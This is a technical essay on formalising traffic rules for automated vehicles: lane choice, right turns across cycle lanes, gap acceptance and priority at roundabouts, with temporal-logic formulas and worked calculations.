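A solid line that forbids crossing in one country may only discourage it in another, so the map should record each line's legal effect as well as its appearance.

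Some rules also depend on the reason for a lane change. Article 11 of the treaty covers traffic so dense that vehicles fill the road and move only as fast as those in front. A driver who is not in the lane nearest the edge may then change lanes only to prepare to turn or to park. The same sideways link is therefore legal for a car that turns at the next junction but not for one moving to a faster lane. A program can attach a condition to the link, such as "open only if the route turns to that side at the next junction".

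Other facts change too quickly for a map. A roadworks crew may paint temporary lines overnight. Some Oregon roads have signals above the lanes, and a driver may not enter a lane under a red one. The map can store the lane and its signal, but the cameras have to detect the signal's colour. Under Article 6, a police officer's directions override all of this. The system therefore needs a layer on top of the stored graph in which perception opens and closes links as the car drives.

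A blocked lane is the most awkward of these cases, because the only way past may be to cross a line that the map marks as off-limits. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo robotaxis lined up in San Francisco behind a van that had apparently parked in the lane. Herger blames the double solid line next to the van for the jam, but the cause is uncertain, because this is a blogger's reading of another driver's video. Eleven months earlier, a Waymo representative had said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the cars now go around a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double yellow line. Both accounts may be right, since a car that will cross the line still needs a gap in the oncoming traffic.

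Oregon law lets drivers go left of the centre line to pass an obstruction if they yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard. In a no-passing zone, they must also stay at least five miles per hour under the speed limit. An engineer can add this to the graph as a link that the vehicle may use only under those conditions. One exception in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* lets drivers cross a double line when signs direct them to the other side because their own side is blocked. A van parked without warning has no such sign, so an automated vehicle in California has to weigh the double line against the duty not to obstruct traffic.

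Making the line easy to cross has risks too. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) reports that a Waymo in Inglewood, California, had stopped left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic.

### The right turn across a cycle lane

On a street where traffic keeps right and a cycle lane runs between the car lane and the kerb, a car that turns right from its own lane cuts across the path of a cyclist coming up from behind and going straight on. Americans call the resulting crash a "right hook".

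Under section 21717 of California's Vehicle Code (1976), which is still in force, a driver whose turn crosses an adjacent bicycle lane must drive into that lane "prior to making the turn". Section 21209 otherwise keeps motor vehicles out of bicycle lanes, except to park, to enter or leave the road, or to prepare for a turn within 200 feet (61 metres) of the intersection.

Oregon drivers may not enter a bike lane "in preparation for a turn", according to the Oregon DMV's *Oregon Traffic Law Basics* (2022), which cites section 811.440 of the state's statutes for the rule. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Driver Manual* repeats it. Section 811.440 makes driving in a bicycle lane an offence but exempts a driver who is "making a turn", without specifying whether that includes moving into the lane beforehand. Another section requires right-turning drivers to approach as close as practicable to the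 "right-hand curb or edge of the roadway", which could suggest that it does. An engineer who worked from the statutes alone could therefore wrongly program a vehicle to enter the bike lane before the turn.

Written in the style of the German intersection rules, with the exceptions for parking and driveways left out, the two laws look like this:

```
California:  G( starts_right_turn and bicycle_lane_on_right ⇒ in_bicycle_lane )
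             G( in_bicycle_lane ⇒ preparing_turn and distance_to_intersection ≤ 61 m )

Oregon:      G( in_bicycle_lane ⇒ making_turn )
```

The first Californian line requires the car to already be in the cycle lane when the turn starts. The Oregon line depends entirely on the definition of "making_turn". If the programmer lets a turn begin when the indicator comes on, the formula permits what the Oregon manual forbids. The definition has to make the turn begin with the car's turning movement at the intersection.

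The treaty's rule is closer to Oregon's. Under Article 1, where a road has a side lane reserved for certain vehicles, the "edge of the carriageway" for everyone else is the edge of the remaining part. A car keeping close to that edge therefore stays beside the cycle lane, and Article 16 requires the turning driver to let other road users pass. Turning drivers in Germany must also let cyclists going the same way pass, whether the cyclists ride on the road or beside it. In towns, goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes must turn right at walking pace when such cyclists can be expected.

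There is a reasonable argument for each approach. BikePortland's *In SF, Uber's robot cars follow Oregon law* (2017) quotes Roger Geller, the bicycle coordinator of Portland, Oregon, who defended his state's rule in 2007 after right hooks had killed two cyclists in two weeks. Geller accepted that the Californian method, in which cars merge into the cycle lane before turning, takes cyclists going straight on out of the turning car's path. But he argued that it suits fit and confident riders and would make most others uncomfortable. Portland later replaced the cycle lane at one junction with a shared lane. Its engineer said that this made the point of conflict clearer, but that its effect on safety was not yet known. California's rule also depends on drivers knowing it. According to the City of Menlo Park's *Turn from the curb, how to avoid right hook collisions* (2023), many drivers there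 stay in their lane until the turn because they believe they are never allowed to enter a bike lane.

Automated cars have also turned right across bike lanes without merging first. The San Francisco Bicycle Coalition's *A Warning to People Who Bike* gives a first-hand account of an Uber car doing this on a demonstration ride, two days before the company began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016. The writer warned Uber staff, who promised to work on the problem. After the launch, Uber told its safety drivers to take over at right turns on streets with bike lanes. Korosec (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Threat to Bicyclists*, reported that an Uber spokeswoman attributed the illegal turns to a programming problem.

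BikePortland noticed that Uber's cars were turning just as Oregon law requires, but Uber may not have programmed Oregon's rule. A car with no rule about cycle lanes would turn the same way if its lane graph had no link into the cycle lane, because it could only turn across the lane. A test in Portland would therefore never reveal the error.

The sensors also have different tasks under the two laws. In Oregon a cyclist may come up alongside at any moment until the car has crossed the lane, so the system has to watch the space to its right and rear throughout the turn. In California the main conflict comes earlier, when the car merges. The 61-metre limit leaves little time for that, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers the distance in 4.4 seconds. If the car slows evenly to 18 kilometres per hour for the turn, braking gently at about 1.4 metres per second squared, it has about 6.5 seconds.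 Moving over takes perhaps five seconds, so the car has to find a gap between cyclists before it reaches the point where it may enter the lane.

### The deadline for moving over

None of these laws converts "in good time" into metres for a car that has to cross ordinary lanes. The system has to work out the distance itself, from its speed, the number of lanes to cross and the time each change takes. Assume that a lane change takes five seconds and that the car needs three seconds to find each gap. A car doing 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) that is two lanes away from its turn lane then needs:

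```
distance = speed × lane changes × (time to find a gap + time to move over)
         = 13.9 m/s × 2 × (3 s + 5 s)
         = 13.9 m/s × 16 s  ≈  222 m
```

The car has to measure this distance back from the start of the solid line, because it is not allowed to change lanes after that point. If the line begins 40 metres before the junction, the car must start looking for a gap when it is 262 metres from the junction.

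Signalling rules set a minimum search time. In Oregon a driver has to signal for at least the last 100 feet (30 metres) before changing lanes, which takes 2.2 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour, within the three seconds allowed. At 30 kilometres per hour it takes 3.7 seconds, so the car has to signal for longer than three seconds before changing lanes, even if the next lane is empty.

The three-second search is realistic only in light traffic. If the next lane is full and moving at the car's speed, the same vehicles stay alongside, so the car has to change speed to reach a gap. If it slows by 2 metres per second, 30 metres of closely spaced vehicles take 15 seconds to pass it.

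How much road has to slide past depends on how busy the lane is. If vehicles are spaced at random, the average stretch is

```
stretch = speed × (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q
```

where q is the number of vehicles per second and T is the gap that the car needs. With T at three seconds, and ignoring the time spent slowing down and speeding up again, two lane changes take the following distances:

| Vehicles per hour in each lane | Average stretch to slide past | Search per lane change | Distance for two lane changes |
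|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 m | 6 s | about 290 m |
| 1,200 | 30 m | 15 s | about 500 m |
| 1,800 | 55 m | 28 s | about 790 m |

These are averages, so a car that starts at exactly this distance will often fail to change lanes in time. Real traffic also differs from the formula. Bunching behind traffic lights makes some searches for a gap longer, and drivers who open a gap when they see an indicator make others shorter.

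In a town, 500 metres is longer than many blocks, so the car may have to choose its lane for the next turn before it has made the current one. The rules about which lane to turn into can then affect whether it needs to change lanes between the turns. If a car turns left and has to turn right 150 metres later, in California it can turn directly into the right-hand lane. In Oregon it turns into the left-hand lane and then has to change lanes once, which takes 111 metres at 50 kilometres per hour even in light traffic.

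If there is a queue in the turn lane, the car must change lanes even earlier. Twelve waiting cars at about 7.5 metres each reach 90 metres back from the junction. If the solid line is 40 metres long, the car has to be in the turn lane 50 metres before the line starts, unless someone in the queue lets it in.

The car could avoid all this by moving over very early, but that can break other rules. Under the treaty, drivers must keep near the edge of the road in normal traffic. On German roads outside towns with three or more lanes in one direction, lorries over 3.5 tonnes and cars with trailers may use the left lane only to get into position for a left turn. In German towns, though, cars and other vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes may choose any marked lane for their direction.

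The lane graph can express the deadline as a penalty on the lane change that rises as the solid line gets closer. One way to set the penalty is to multiply the probability of missing the turn by the time a detour would take. If the detour takes 72 seconds and a car starting 300 metres out misses the turn one time in ten, the penalty is about 7 seconds. If a car starting 100 metres out misses it half the time, the penalty is 36 seconds, and the search may return a route that avoids the lane change.

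### When the car has missed its chance

Sometimes the car will still be in the wrong lane when it reaches or nears the solid line. It can then force its way in, stop and wait for a gap, or drive on and find another route.

A car may not legally force its way into a lane. Section 7 of the StVO allows a lane change only if it cannot endanger others, and Oregon requires "reasonable safety". The danger is greatest when the car has slowed down to look for a gap. Suppose it changes lanes while travelling at 2 metres per second, 25 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 50 kilometres per hour. If the other driver takes one second to react, that driver has to brake at about 5.4 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is hard braking.

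A car may legally ask to be let into the next lane by signalling, matching that lane's speed and waiting for someone to drop back. Under Section 11 of the StVO, a driver may rely on another's waiver of priority only after the two have reached an understanding, which human drivers do with a nod or a wave. An automated car can look for a gap that keeps growing while its indicator is on, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts as an understanding.

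Stopping to wait is harder to justify legally. Article 7 of the treaty forbids obstructing traffic, Article 13 forbids driving abnormally slowly without proper cause, and the StVO forbids hindering others more than the circumstances make unavoidable. A pause of a second or two at the end of a lane change would probably be lawful, but a long stop in a moving lane probably wouldn't be, because the driver could have gone on.

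Stopping also causes a lot of delay for other people. Suppose the car stops for 20 seconds in a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, and the queue behind it then clears at one vehicle every two seconds. The queue is gone a minute after the car first stops, but by then it has delayed 20 vehicles by a total of about 200 seconds. A 600-metre detour at an average of 30 kilometres per hour takes the car's own passengers 72 seconds and delays almost nobody else.

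The law clearly permits a car in the wrong lane for its turn to drive on, as long as it obeys the arrows in that lane. The Oregon manual advises human drivers in the wrong lane at an intersection to go on to the next one, because driving around the block is safer than a last-minute lane change. Driving on is also easy to program, since the system just reruns its route search from its current lane. The detour may be several kilometres if the car has just missed the last turn before a bridge, but that doesn't make the lane change legal.

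A system can also break the law by following its route when its lane doesn't allow that movement. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers the car while a human driver supervises. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for through traffic. These eleven reports, from an estimated 2.9 million vehicles, are a poor guide to how often this happens, since many drivers would correct the car and never report it. The document does not establish a cause. The software may have misread the arrows, or read them correctly and followed its route anyway. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that December, NHTSA told Tesla that it would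 assess how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

Misreading the arrows is a perception problem, but if the car reads them correctly and ignores them, the planner needs to rule out the movements they prohibit. An engineer can tell which happened if the system records, for each junction, the lane it estimated it was in, the movements it classified as legal from that lane, and when it stopped trying to change lanes.

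Rerouting can send the car around the block only to miss the same turn again. The simplest remedy is to raise the expected search time for that approach after each failure, so that the car starts looking earlier or the route search finds a way to arrive in the correct lane. For example, three right turns can replace a left turn that the car keeps missing.

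## Entering a roundabout: who waits and how large a gap is enough

Once a car is in the correct approach lane, it has to decide whether to wait at the edge of the roundabout. The law on who goes first is not fully uniform. The car also needs a figure for how far away the next vehicle must be before it can enter, which traffic codes don't specify.

### Signs create the priority

In Germany, priority at a roundabout depends on the signs rather than the shape of the junction. Under section 8(1a) of the road traffic regulations (StVO, Bundesministerium der Justiz), traffic on the ring has priority where sign 205 (yield) and sign 215 (a blue disc with three circling arrows) stand together at the entry. Where an entry has no priority signs, right before left applies, so circulating cars must wait for entering ones. German law has no general definition of a roundabout, according to the German parliament's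 research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019).

A rule checker also has to account for other effects of the two signs. Sign 215 forbids stopping on the ring and, in principle, driving across the central island. Where both signs are posted, drivers must not indicate as they enter. A yield sign on its own still overrides the right-before-left rule, but it does not ban indicating.

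Article 41b of the Swiss traffic rules, which Touring Club Schweiz's *Der Kreisverkehr* (2017) reprints, depends on the same pair of signs. Drivers must slow down before entering and give priority to vehicles approaching from the left on the ring. The brochure stresses that the roundabout sign alone does not create this priority.

Britain has the opposite default. Rule 185 of the Highway Code gives priority to traffic from the right "unless directed otherwise by signs, road markings or traffic lights", and some markings let drivers enter without giving way. The table lists three other arrangements.

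| Place | Who waits at the entry | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Switzerland | The entering driver | A yield sign together with the roundabout sign |
| Great Britain | The entering driver | The default rule, unless signs, markings or lights change it |
| Massachusetts | The entering driver | A state law that covers every "rotary intersection" |
| Place de l'Étoile, Paris | The circulating driver | Priority to the right |
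| Most roundabouts in Jersey | Drivers enter in turn | A local rule called "filter in turn" |

According to Touring Club Schweiz, junctions like the Place de l'Étoile look the same as ordinary roundabouts but have different signs or none. A system that infers priority from the road's shape would therefore get priority wrong at these junctions. The lane graph should store who has priority at each entry, and the cameras should confirm it from the signs.

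Test questions can miss this problem. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on regional driving rules, treats roundabout entry as varying by country, but the expected action is to yield in the UK, the US, China, Japan and Singapore. The regional differences it includes are in the traffic, such as scooters cutting in at Chinese entries. A model that had learned only these cases would fail to yield to entering vehicles at the Place de l'Étoile, where circulating traffic must give way.

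### How the ring got its priority

Most circular junctions now give priority to circulating traffic, but this rule is much newer than circular junctions themselves. Where entering traffic has priority, circulating cars may have to stop at every entry they pass, so a busy ring can fill up with cars that cannot reach their exits. From about 1956, several English towns tried giving priority to circulating traffic instead. Official trials in 1963 found that this improved flow by up to 10 per cent, and the United Kingdom adopted the rule in 1966.

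Other countries followed slowly. France changed the rule on its national roads in 1983, Norway put yield signs at all its roundabout entries in 1985, and Switzerland introduced the rule in 1987. Hungary still gave entering traffic priority in the 1970s. *Capacity of Single-lane Roundabouts in Hungary* (Al Hasanat, Alothman and AlHarasees, 2025) recounts that the country's roundabouts were so unsafe that the authorities replaced them with traffic lights one after another. Hungary's first modern roundabout opened in 1991.

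The new priority rule made a simple layout possible. Touring Club Schweiz counts 8 points where paths cross, join or part at a four-arm roundabout and 32 at a four-arm crossroads.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and long lorries

A car often has to cross a pedestrian crossing before it enters the roundabout. Wisconsin's Department of Transportation (DOT) advises drivers in *How roundabouts work* to yield to pedestrians and cyclists both when entering and when leaving. Iowa DOT adds in *Roundabouts Frequently Asked Questions* that drivers should never stop on the crossing while they wait at the yield line.

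A planner should therefore decide separately whether to drive over the pedestrian crossing and whether to enter the ring. Swiss crossings lie four to five metres back from the ring, which leaves room for one ordinary car to wait between the crossing and the yield line. The next car in the queue has to stay behind the crossing until that space is free, even if no pedestrian is in sight. A six-metre delivery van doesn't fit in the space, so it should start over the crossing only when it can also enter the ring.

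Drivers easily misjudge cyclists. Under Article 41b, cyclists on a Swiss roundabout need not keep to the right, and Touring Club Schweiz advises confident ones to ride near the middle of the lane. It says failure to give way is the main cause of collisions with cyclists at roundabouts, and warns that electric bicycles can be much faster than they look. *ROSA* (2026) points out that an automated car cannot use eye contact to resolve an unclear situation. It proposes a system that predicts where cyclists and pedestrians will go and advises drivers on their speed in advance.

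Some American states also give priority to long vehicles, because a lorry often needs more than one lane to get round a roundabout. The wording of these laws varies in ways that matter to a program. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2015 Wisconsin Act 139* (2016) covers vehicles at least 40 feet (12.2 metres) long or 10 feet (3.05 metres) wide. Other drivers must yield to them when both are "approaching or driving through" a roundabout at about the same time. Read literally, this requires a car already on the ring to let in a lorry that is still approaching.

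Indiana's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Right-of-way in a roundabout* (2026), has the same size limits but expressly exempts drivers on the ring from yielding to a large vehicle that is only approaching. Arizona Legislature's *Roundabouts; large trucks; definitions* contains the same exemption and requires signs about the rule at most roundabouts. Colorado's law, in Public.Law's *Yielding right-of-way in roundabouts*, starts at 35 feet and also exempts drivers from yielding to a large vehicle behind them. Carmel, Indiana's ordinance, published as American Legal Publishing's *Large Vehicles in Roundabouts* (2016), resembles Wisconsin's law but sets the width at 8.5 feet (2.6 metres).

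| Place | Vehicles with priority | Must a car on the ring yield to one still approaching? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | At least 40 ft long or 10 ft wide | Yes, if they would meet |
| Indiana, Arizona | At least 40 ft long or 10 ft wide | No |
| Colorado | Over 35 ft long or 10 ft wide | No |
| Carmel, Indiana (city ordinance) | At least 40 ft long or 8.5 ft wide | Yes, if they would meet |

Under all three of these state laws and Wisconsin's, when two large vehicles meet, the one on the right yields to the one on the left.

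An automated car in Wisconsin has to measure the length of other vehicles, and a 12-metre city bus falls just below the limit. A 20-centimetre error would change whether the car must yield to the bus, so the car should yield whenever the measurement is close to the limit. It also can't expect other drivers to know the rule. *Roundabout Trap* (2019), by the law firm Axley, describes the public as largely unaware of it, while many lorry drivers rely on it. The firm also argues that lorries have a weaker position on roundabouts with marked lanes, where a companion section lets them leave their lane only "with due regard for all other traffic".

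### The entry rule as a formula

The six questions from the section on formalization give these answers for a German entry with both signs.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The driver about to enter |
| To whom? | Vehicles on the ring |
| Where? | The stretch of ring that the entering path joins |
| What starts the duty? | A circulating vehicle is close enough to reach that stretch soon |
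| What ends it? | The vehicle has passed the entry or left the ring before it |
| Exceptions? | Directions from police or traffic lights |

In the style of the German intersection rules, this becomes:

```
G( ring_priority(entry) and at_entry(ego, entry)
   and on_ring(other) and can_reach(other, entry)
   ⇒  G not_disturb(ego, other)  or  not on_ring(ego) )
```

Only the definition of "ring_priority" changes between countries. In Germany and Switzerland, it is true if the two signs are at the entry. In Britain, it is true unless a sign, marking or light indicates otherwise. At the Place de l'Étoile, it is false. If it is false because right-before-left applies, a second formula has to require the circulating car to yield.

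The predicate "can_reach" needs distances measured along the road in the direction of travel. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) defines a map with distances measured this way. On a ring with a circumference of 88 metres, a car three metres past the entry must travel another 85 metres to reach it again. Straight-line distance would make the same car look like an immediate threat.

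*Task Formalization for Autonomous Driving Turning at Roundabouts with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) translates Chinese traffic regulations into signal temporal logic specifications for the tasks a car performs at an urban roundabout. The paper uses these specifications for path planning and tests the method in numerical experiments. The experiments show that a planner can work with such rules, but not how well the rules work in real traffic.

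Signal temporal logic builds its predicates from measurements. For example, "the other car arrives at least five seconds from now" becomes "arrival time minus five is at least zero". If the car will arrive in 6.2 seconds, the margin is 1.2 seconds and the rule holds. If it will arrive in 4.4 seconds, the margin is −0.6 seconds and the rule fails. When two conditions are joined by "and", the result is the smaller of their margins, and for "always" it is the smallest margin over time. A planner can then choose the lawful entry with the larger margin. The engineer must first put seconds and metres on a common scale so that their margins can be compared.

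For a yield rule, the choice of measurement matters as much as the language, and time is a better measure than distance. *REDriver* (2024), a system that keeps a car within traffic rules while it drives, uses a language of this family that can express Chinese and Singaporean traffic law. One of its predicates checks whether a vehicle with priority is within a given number of metres ahead. But a vehicle covers 20 metres in 2.4 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour and in 7.2 seconds at 10 kilometres per hour.

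### How far away the next car has to be

Suppose the automated car is standing at the line. It has to travel about 12 metres before its rear bumper is past the point where its path joins the ring: 7.5 metres to reach that point and 4.5 metres for its own length. At a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared, this takes:

```
time     = √(2 × 12 m / 1.5 m/s²)  =  4.0 s
distance = 8.33 m/s × (4.0 s + 1.0 s)  ≈  42 m
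```

The second line adds the one-second margin from the German intersection rules, for a circulating car assumed to be travelling at 30 kilometres per hour (8.33 metres per second). The automated car has to wait if that car is less than about 42 metres from the joining point.

This is not enough, because the entering car stays on the ring instead of just crossing the other car's path. After four seconds it is doing only 22 kilometres per hour, with a faster car coming up behind it. Entering just ahead of another driver takes away the following distance that section 4 of the StVO requires that driver to keep.

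The extra distance is easy to calculate. While the entering car accelerates steadily to the ring speed v, the circulating car covers twice as much road, so it gains v²/(2a), where a is the acceleration. The circulating car therefore has to be this far from the joining point at the start:

```
distance = 12 m + v²/(2a) + following distance
```

The table sets the following distance in metres at half the speedometer reading. The StVO prescribes that figure only in special cases, such as when vehicles exempt from its winter tyre requirement drive on snow or ice. The third column shows how much room would be left between the bumpers if the entering car applied only the crossing rule and the other driver did not slow down.

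| Speed on the ring | Crossing rule | Room left between bumpers | Merging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 28 m | 5.5 m | 32 m (5.8 s) |
| 30 km/h | 42 m | 6.5 m | 50 m (6.0 s) |
| 40 km/h | 56 m | 2.4 m | 73 m (6.6 s) |

On a fast roundabout, a car that obeys the crossing rule exactly would end up 2.4 metres in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h.

A stricter derivation gives a similar following distance. Mansion, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, write a safety distance called RSS in signal temporal logic. The distance depends on the rear driver's reaction time and how hard each car can brake. At 30 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of one second, the rear car braking gently (4 metres per second squared) and the front car braking hard (8), it is about 12.7 metres, compared with 15 under the table's rule.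 This calculation leaves out the acceleration that RSS allows for during the reaction time, which would increase the distance.

The definition of "not_disturb" therefore needs two parts:

```
not_disturb(ego, other) =
      arrival(other) ≥ clearing(ego) + 1.0 s
  and distance_behind(ego, other) ≥ 1.8 s × speed(other)
```

A 1.8-second gap, measured in metres, is half the speedometer reading in km/h. The first condition matters while the two paths meet, and the second must hold from the moment the cars share a lane.

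These distances assume that the circulating driver does not slow down. Section 8(2) of the StVO is less strict. It forbids the entering driver to endanger those with priority or hinder them "wesentlich" (substantially), so making a circulating driver slow slightly is lawful. How much slowing a program may count on depends on where substantial hindrance begins, and the regulation gives no figure for that.

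A car that is still moving needs a much smaller gap. If it reaches the line at 18 kilometres per hour, it clears the 12 metres in 1.9 seconds, and the merging rule for a 30 km/h ring requires only 31 metres, or 3.7 seconds. But the car has to commit about four metres before the line, while it can still stop, and the circulating car must be around 38 metres away then. *ROSA-RL* (2026) builds on this idea with a speed advisory system, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusts a car's speed on the approach so that it arrives as a gap opens.

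Measures from other fields need care when used in a yield rule. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) rates how critical an entry was by comparing the estimated times at which the entering and circulating cars reach the point where their lanes cross. It considers only circulating vehicles within 40 metres. That range suits generating test scenes, but in a yield rule it would miss a car farther away that matters at 30 kilometres per hour. The estimate also relies on current speed, so a car waiting at the line would appear to need thousands of seconds to reach the crossing point.

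### What human drivers accept

The critical gap is the shortest gap that an entering driver will accept. Researchers can't observe it directly, because a driver who takes a six-second gap might also have taken a four-second one. Al Hasanat and colleagues estimated it with Raff's graphical method. One curve shows the share of accepted gaps that were shorter than a given length, and the other shows the share of rejected gaps that were longer. The critical gap is the length at which the curves cross.

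Researchers found critical gaps between 2.41 and 3.46 seconds on video of 41 entries to 13 Hungarian roundabouts. They also list averages from other countries, which are 2.2 seconds in India, about 3.2 in the Netherlands, 4.1 in Germany and 4.7 to 5.1 in Denmark. The American *Highway Capacity Manual* of 2016 assumes 5 seconds. Some of this spread comes from differences in method, since there are more than 30 ways to estimate a critical gap.

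The car in the calculation needs a gap of 6.0 seconds from a standstill at 30 kilometres per hour, well above every figure in that list. Human drivers manage with less partly because they accelerate harder and are often still rolling, and the rolling car's 3.7 seconds falls within their range. Some also enter in front of circulating cars that then have to slow down, which researchers call limited priority. Critical gaps measured in such traffic include these entries, so a program that copied them would also copy some failures to give way.

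*Investigating Mixed Logit Analysis of Critical Headways at a Single-Lane Instrumented Roundabout* examined 29,403 vehicles whose drivers had rejected at least two gaps, and its results suggest that drivers may also change their critical gap while they wait. In *Human decision-making at roundabouts*, pairs of people drove towards the same roundabout in linked virtual-reality simulators. Each driver's distance and speed strongly influenced who went first. An automated car that predicts other drivers' behaviour from the priority rule alone will therefore sometimes be wrong.

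### False signals, blocked views and four cars at once

A circulating car with its right indicator on (in countries that drive on the right) is probably about to leave, in which case the entering car need not wait for it. However, drivers do not signal reliably. Belz (2017), in *Investigating the role of exiting vehicles and turn indicator usage*, analysed 40 hours of video from single-lane roundabouts in Vermont, New York and Alaska. Only 53.5, 36.9 and 49.0 per cent of exiting drivers signalled at the three sites. Entering drivers often gave way to cars that turned out to be leaving, and more than 80 per cent of those cars had not signalled.

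A missing exit signal delays the automated car, but a false one can cause a collision. Suppose a roundabout has four arms spaced 22 metres apart along the middle of its lane, and a car travelling at 20 kilometres per hour signals an exit 20 metres before the automated car's joining point. If that car stays on the ring, it reaches the joining point in 3.6 seconds, before the automated car has finished its four-second entry.

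The safe rule is to treat the other car as circulating until its path shows otherwise. Belz puts the point where the path becomes clear about halfway between two arms, which is 11 metres or two seconds before the joining point here. The automated car can prepare by rolling slowly towards the line while it can still stop. Touring Club Schweiz similarly advises human drivers to assume an exit only if the other driver signals one, and to watch the car's path as well because some drivers signal wrongly. ROSA-RL uses probabilities of conflict, so a signal can raise the chance of an exit without making it certain.

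At 20 kilometres per hour, the merging rule requires a clear 32 metres, but the previous arm is only 22 metres away. The relevant car may therefore still be on the previous approach road, or out of view on the far side of the central island, which Swiss design guidance deliberately makes hard to see across. This is a practical reason for Touring Club Schweiz's advice to yield to any vehicle from the left that the driver might hinder, even if it has not reached the ring.

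A common method is to assume that a car is just out of view and approaching at a plausible speed. If a hedge limits the view to 20 metres, the assumed car could arrive in 3.6 seconds, which is too soon for the automated car to enter from a standstill. Section 8(2) of the StVO then allows the driver to edge carefully into the junction until the view opens up. The formula needs an exception for creeping forward at walking pace, because otherwise the car would either break the rule as soon as its front crossed the line or wait behind the hedge indefinitely.

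The same advice about vehicles not yet on the ring can also deadlock a junction, just as the right-before-left rule can at an unsigned crossroads. If four cars reach four entries together, each waits for the one on its left. Rule 185 can cause the same deadlock, with each car waiting for the one on its right, because it gives priority to traffic "approaching" from that side. Section 8(1a) of the StVO gives priority only to traffic on the ring, so under German signs all four cars may enter at once.

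Cars that start from neighbouring entries at the same time also have room to do so. Each takes more than six seconds to travel the 30 metres or so to the point where the next one joined, and the next car clears that point in four. A program can therefore yield to a car at the previous entry only if that car is moving and would arrive inside the margin. If that car has stood still for a second or two, the automated car may start slowly and stop again if the other moves.

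A car should sometimes wait even when nobody has priority over it. Section 11 of the StVO forbids entering a junction in stalled traffic if the car would have to wait inside the junction. Rule 185 also advises drivers to look ahead before moving off and make sure the vehicle in front has gone.

### The cost of waiting too long

A very large margin makes entry safer for each car, but it can block the approach. Al Hasanat and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of vehicles per hour that can enter:

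```
capacity = (3600 / f) × e^( −(c − f/2) × q / 3600 )
```

Here c is the critical gap in seconds, f is the time between two queued cars entering through the same gap, and q is the number of circulating vehicles per hour. When f is 2.6 seconds, the American value, and q is 900, the critical gap has a large effect. The last column gives the average time a car at the front of the queue would wait if the circulating vehicles were spaced at random.

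| Critical gap | Vehicles that can enter per hour | Average wait at the front |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 905 | 1.5 s |
| 5 s | 549 | 5.0 s |
| 6 s | 428 | 7.9 s |
| 8 s | 259 | 17.6 s |

If 400 vehicles an hour arrive and every driver waits for an eight-second gap, the queue grows by about 140 vehicles an hour. A single automated car among human drivers delays traffic far less, since about two cars would join the queue behind it during its average wait. The delay grows with the number of automated cars.

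The StVO forbids driving so slowly without good reason that traffic backs up, though a car waiting because of a real conflict has a good reason. Test designers also penalise hesitation. *OVPD* (2026), a dataset from the OnSite autonomous driving challenge, lists its roundabout scenario under traffic efficiency and says the car should enter "at an appropriate gap".

Caution does not guarantee safety either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the Mcity test track in Michigan. Autoware merged into a roundabout in 120 runs. Eight ended in a collision, and in 94 others it was more cautious before entering than the researchers' normal range. The team gave Autoware the exact positions of the other vehicles, so perception errors cannot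 explain either result.

Faster acceleration shortens the wait without reducing the circulating driver's following distance, though passengers feel a firmer start. If the car accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, the merging rule on a 30 km/h ring requires a gap of 41 metres, or 4.9 seconds, instead of 6.0 seconds. With 900 vehicles an hour on the ring, the average wait falls from about eight seconds to under five.

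## Keeping the right lane inside a roundabout and leaving it

A car in a single-lane roundabout only has to recognise its exit. In a two-lane roundabout, the lane it chose on the approach determines whether it must cross other traffic to leave.

### Which lane for which exit

Rule 186, reproduced in The Highway Code's *Using roundabouts*, bases lane choice on the exit, unless signs or markings direct otherwise. For a first exit to the left, the driver approaches in the left-hand lane and stays left. For an exit to the right, or a full circle, the driver approaches in the right-hand lane and stays right until moving over to leave. For exits in between, the driver should pick "the appropriate lane".

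Northern Ireland's official guidance, nidirect's *Appendix*, is more specific about the exits in between. It treats a six-arm roundabout as a clock face that the driver enters at six o'clock. Drivers use the left lane for the exits at eight and ten o'clock and the right lane for those at two and four. For twelve o'clock they normally use the left lane, but the right is acceptable. A program should therefore store the angle of each exit as well as its number, because the third exit is straight ahead here but a right turn on a roundabout with four evenly spaced arms.

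The Queensland Government's *Roundabout rules* are similar, since Australians also drive on the left. Drivers turning left use the left lane, drivers turning right use the right lane, and everyone must follow lane arrows. The guidance does not specify a lane for going straight on.

Continental Europe has two conventions. In his dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Einfluss verschiedener internationaler Verkehrsregelungen auf die Kapazität von zweistreifigen Kreisverkehren*, Wachsmann (2025) looked for lane rules in the EU, Switzerland and Britain. He found a law or recommendation in only six countries, but warns that he may have missed others because of language barriers.

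| Place | First exit | Straight on | Later exits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Outer lane | "Appropriate" lane | Inner lane | Advice |
| Germany, France, Switzerland | Outer lane | Outer lane | Inner lane | Recommended by motoring organisations |
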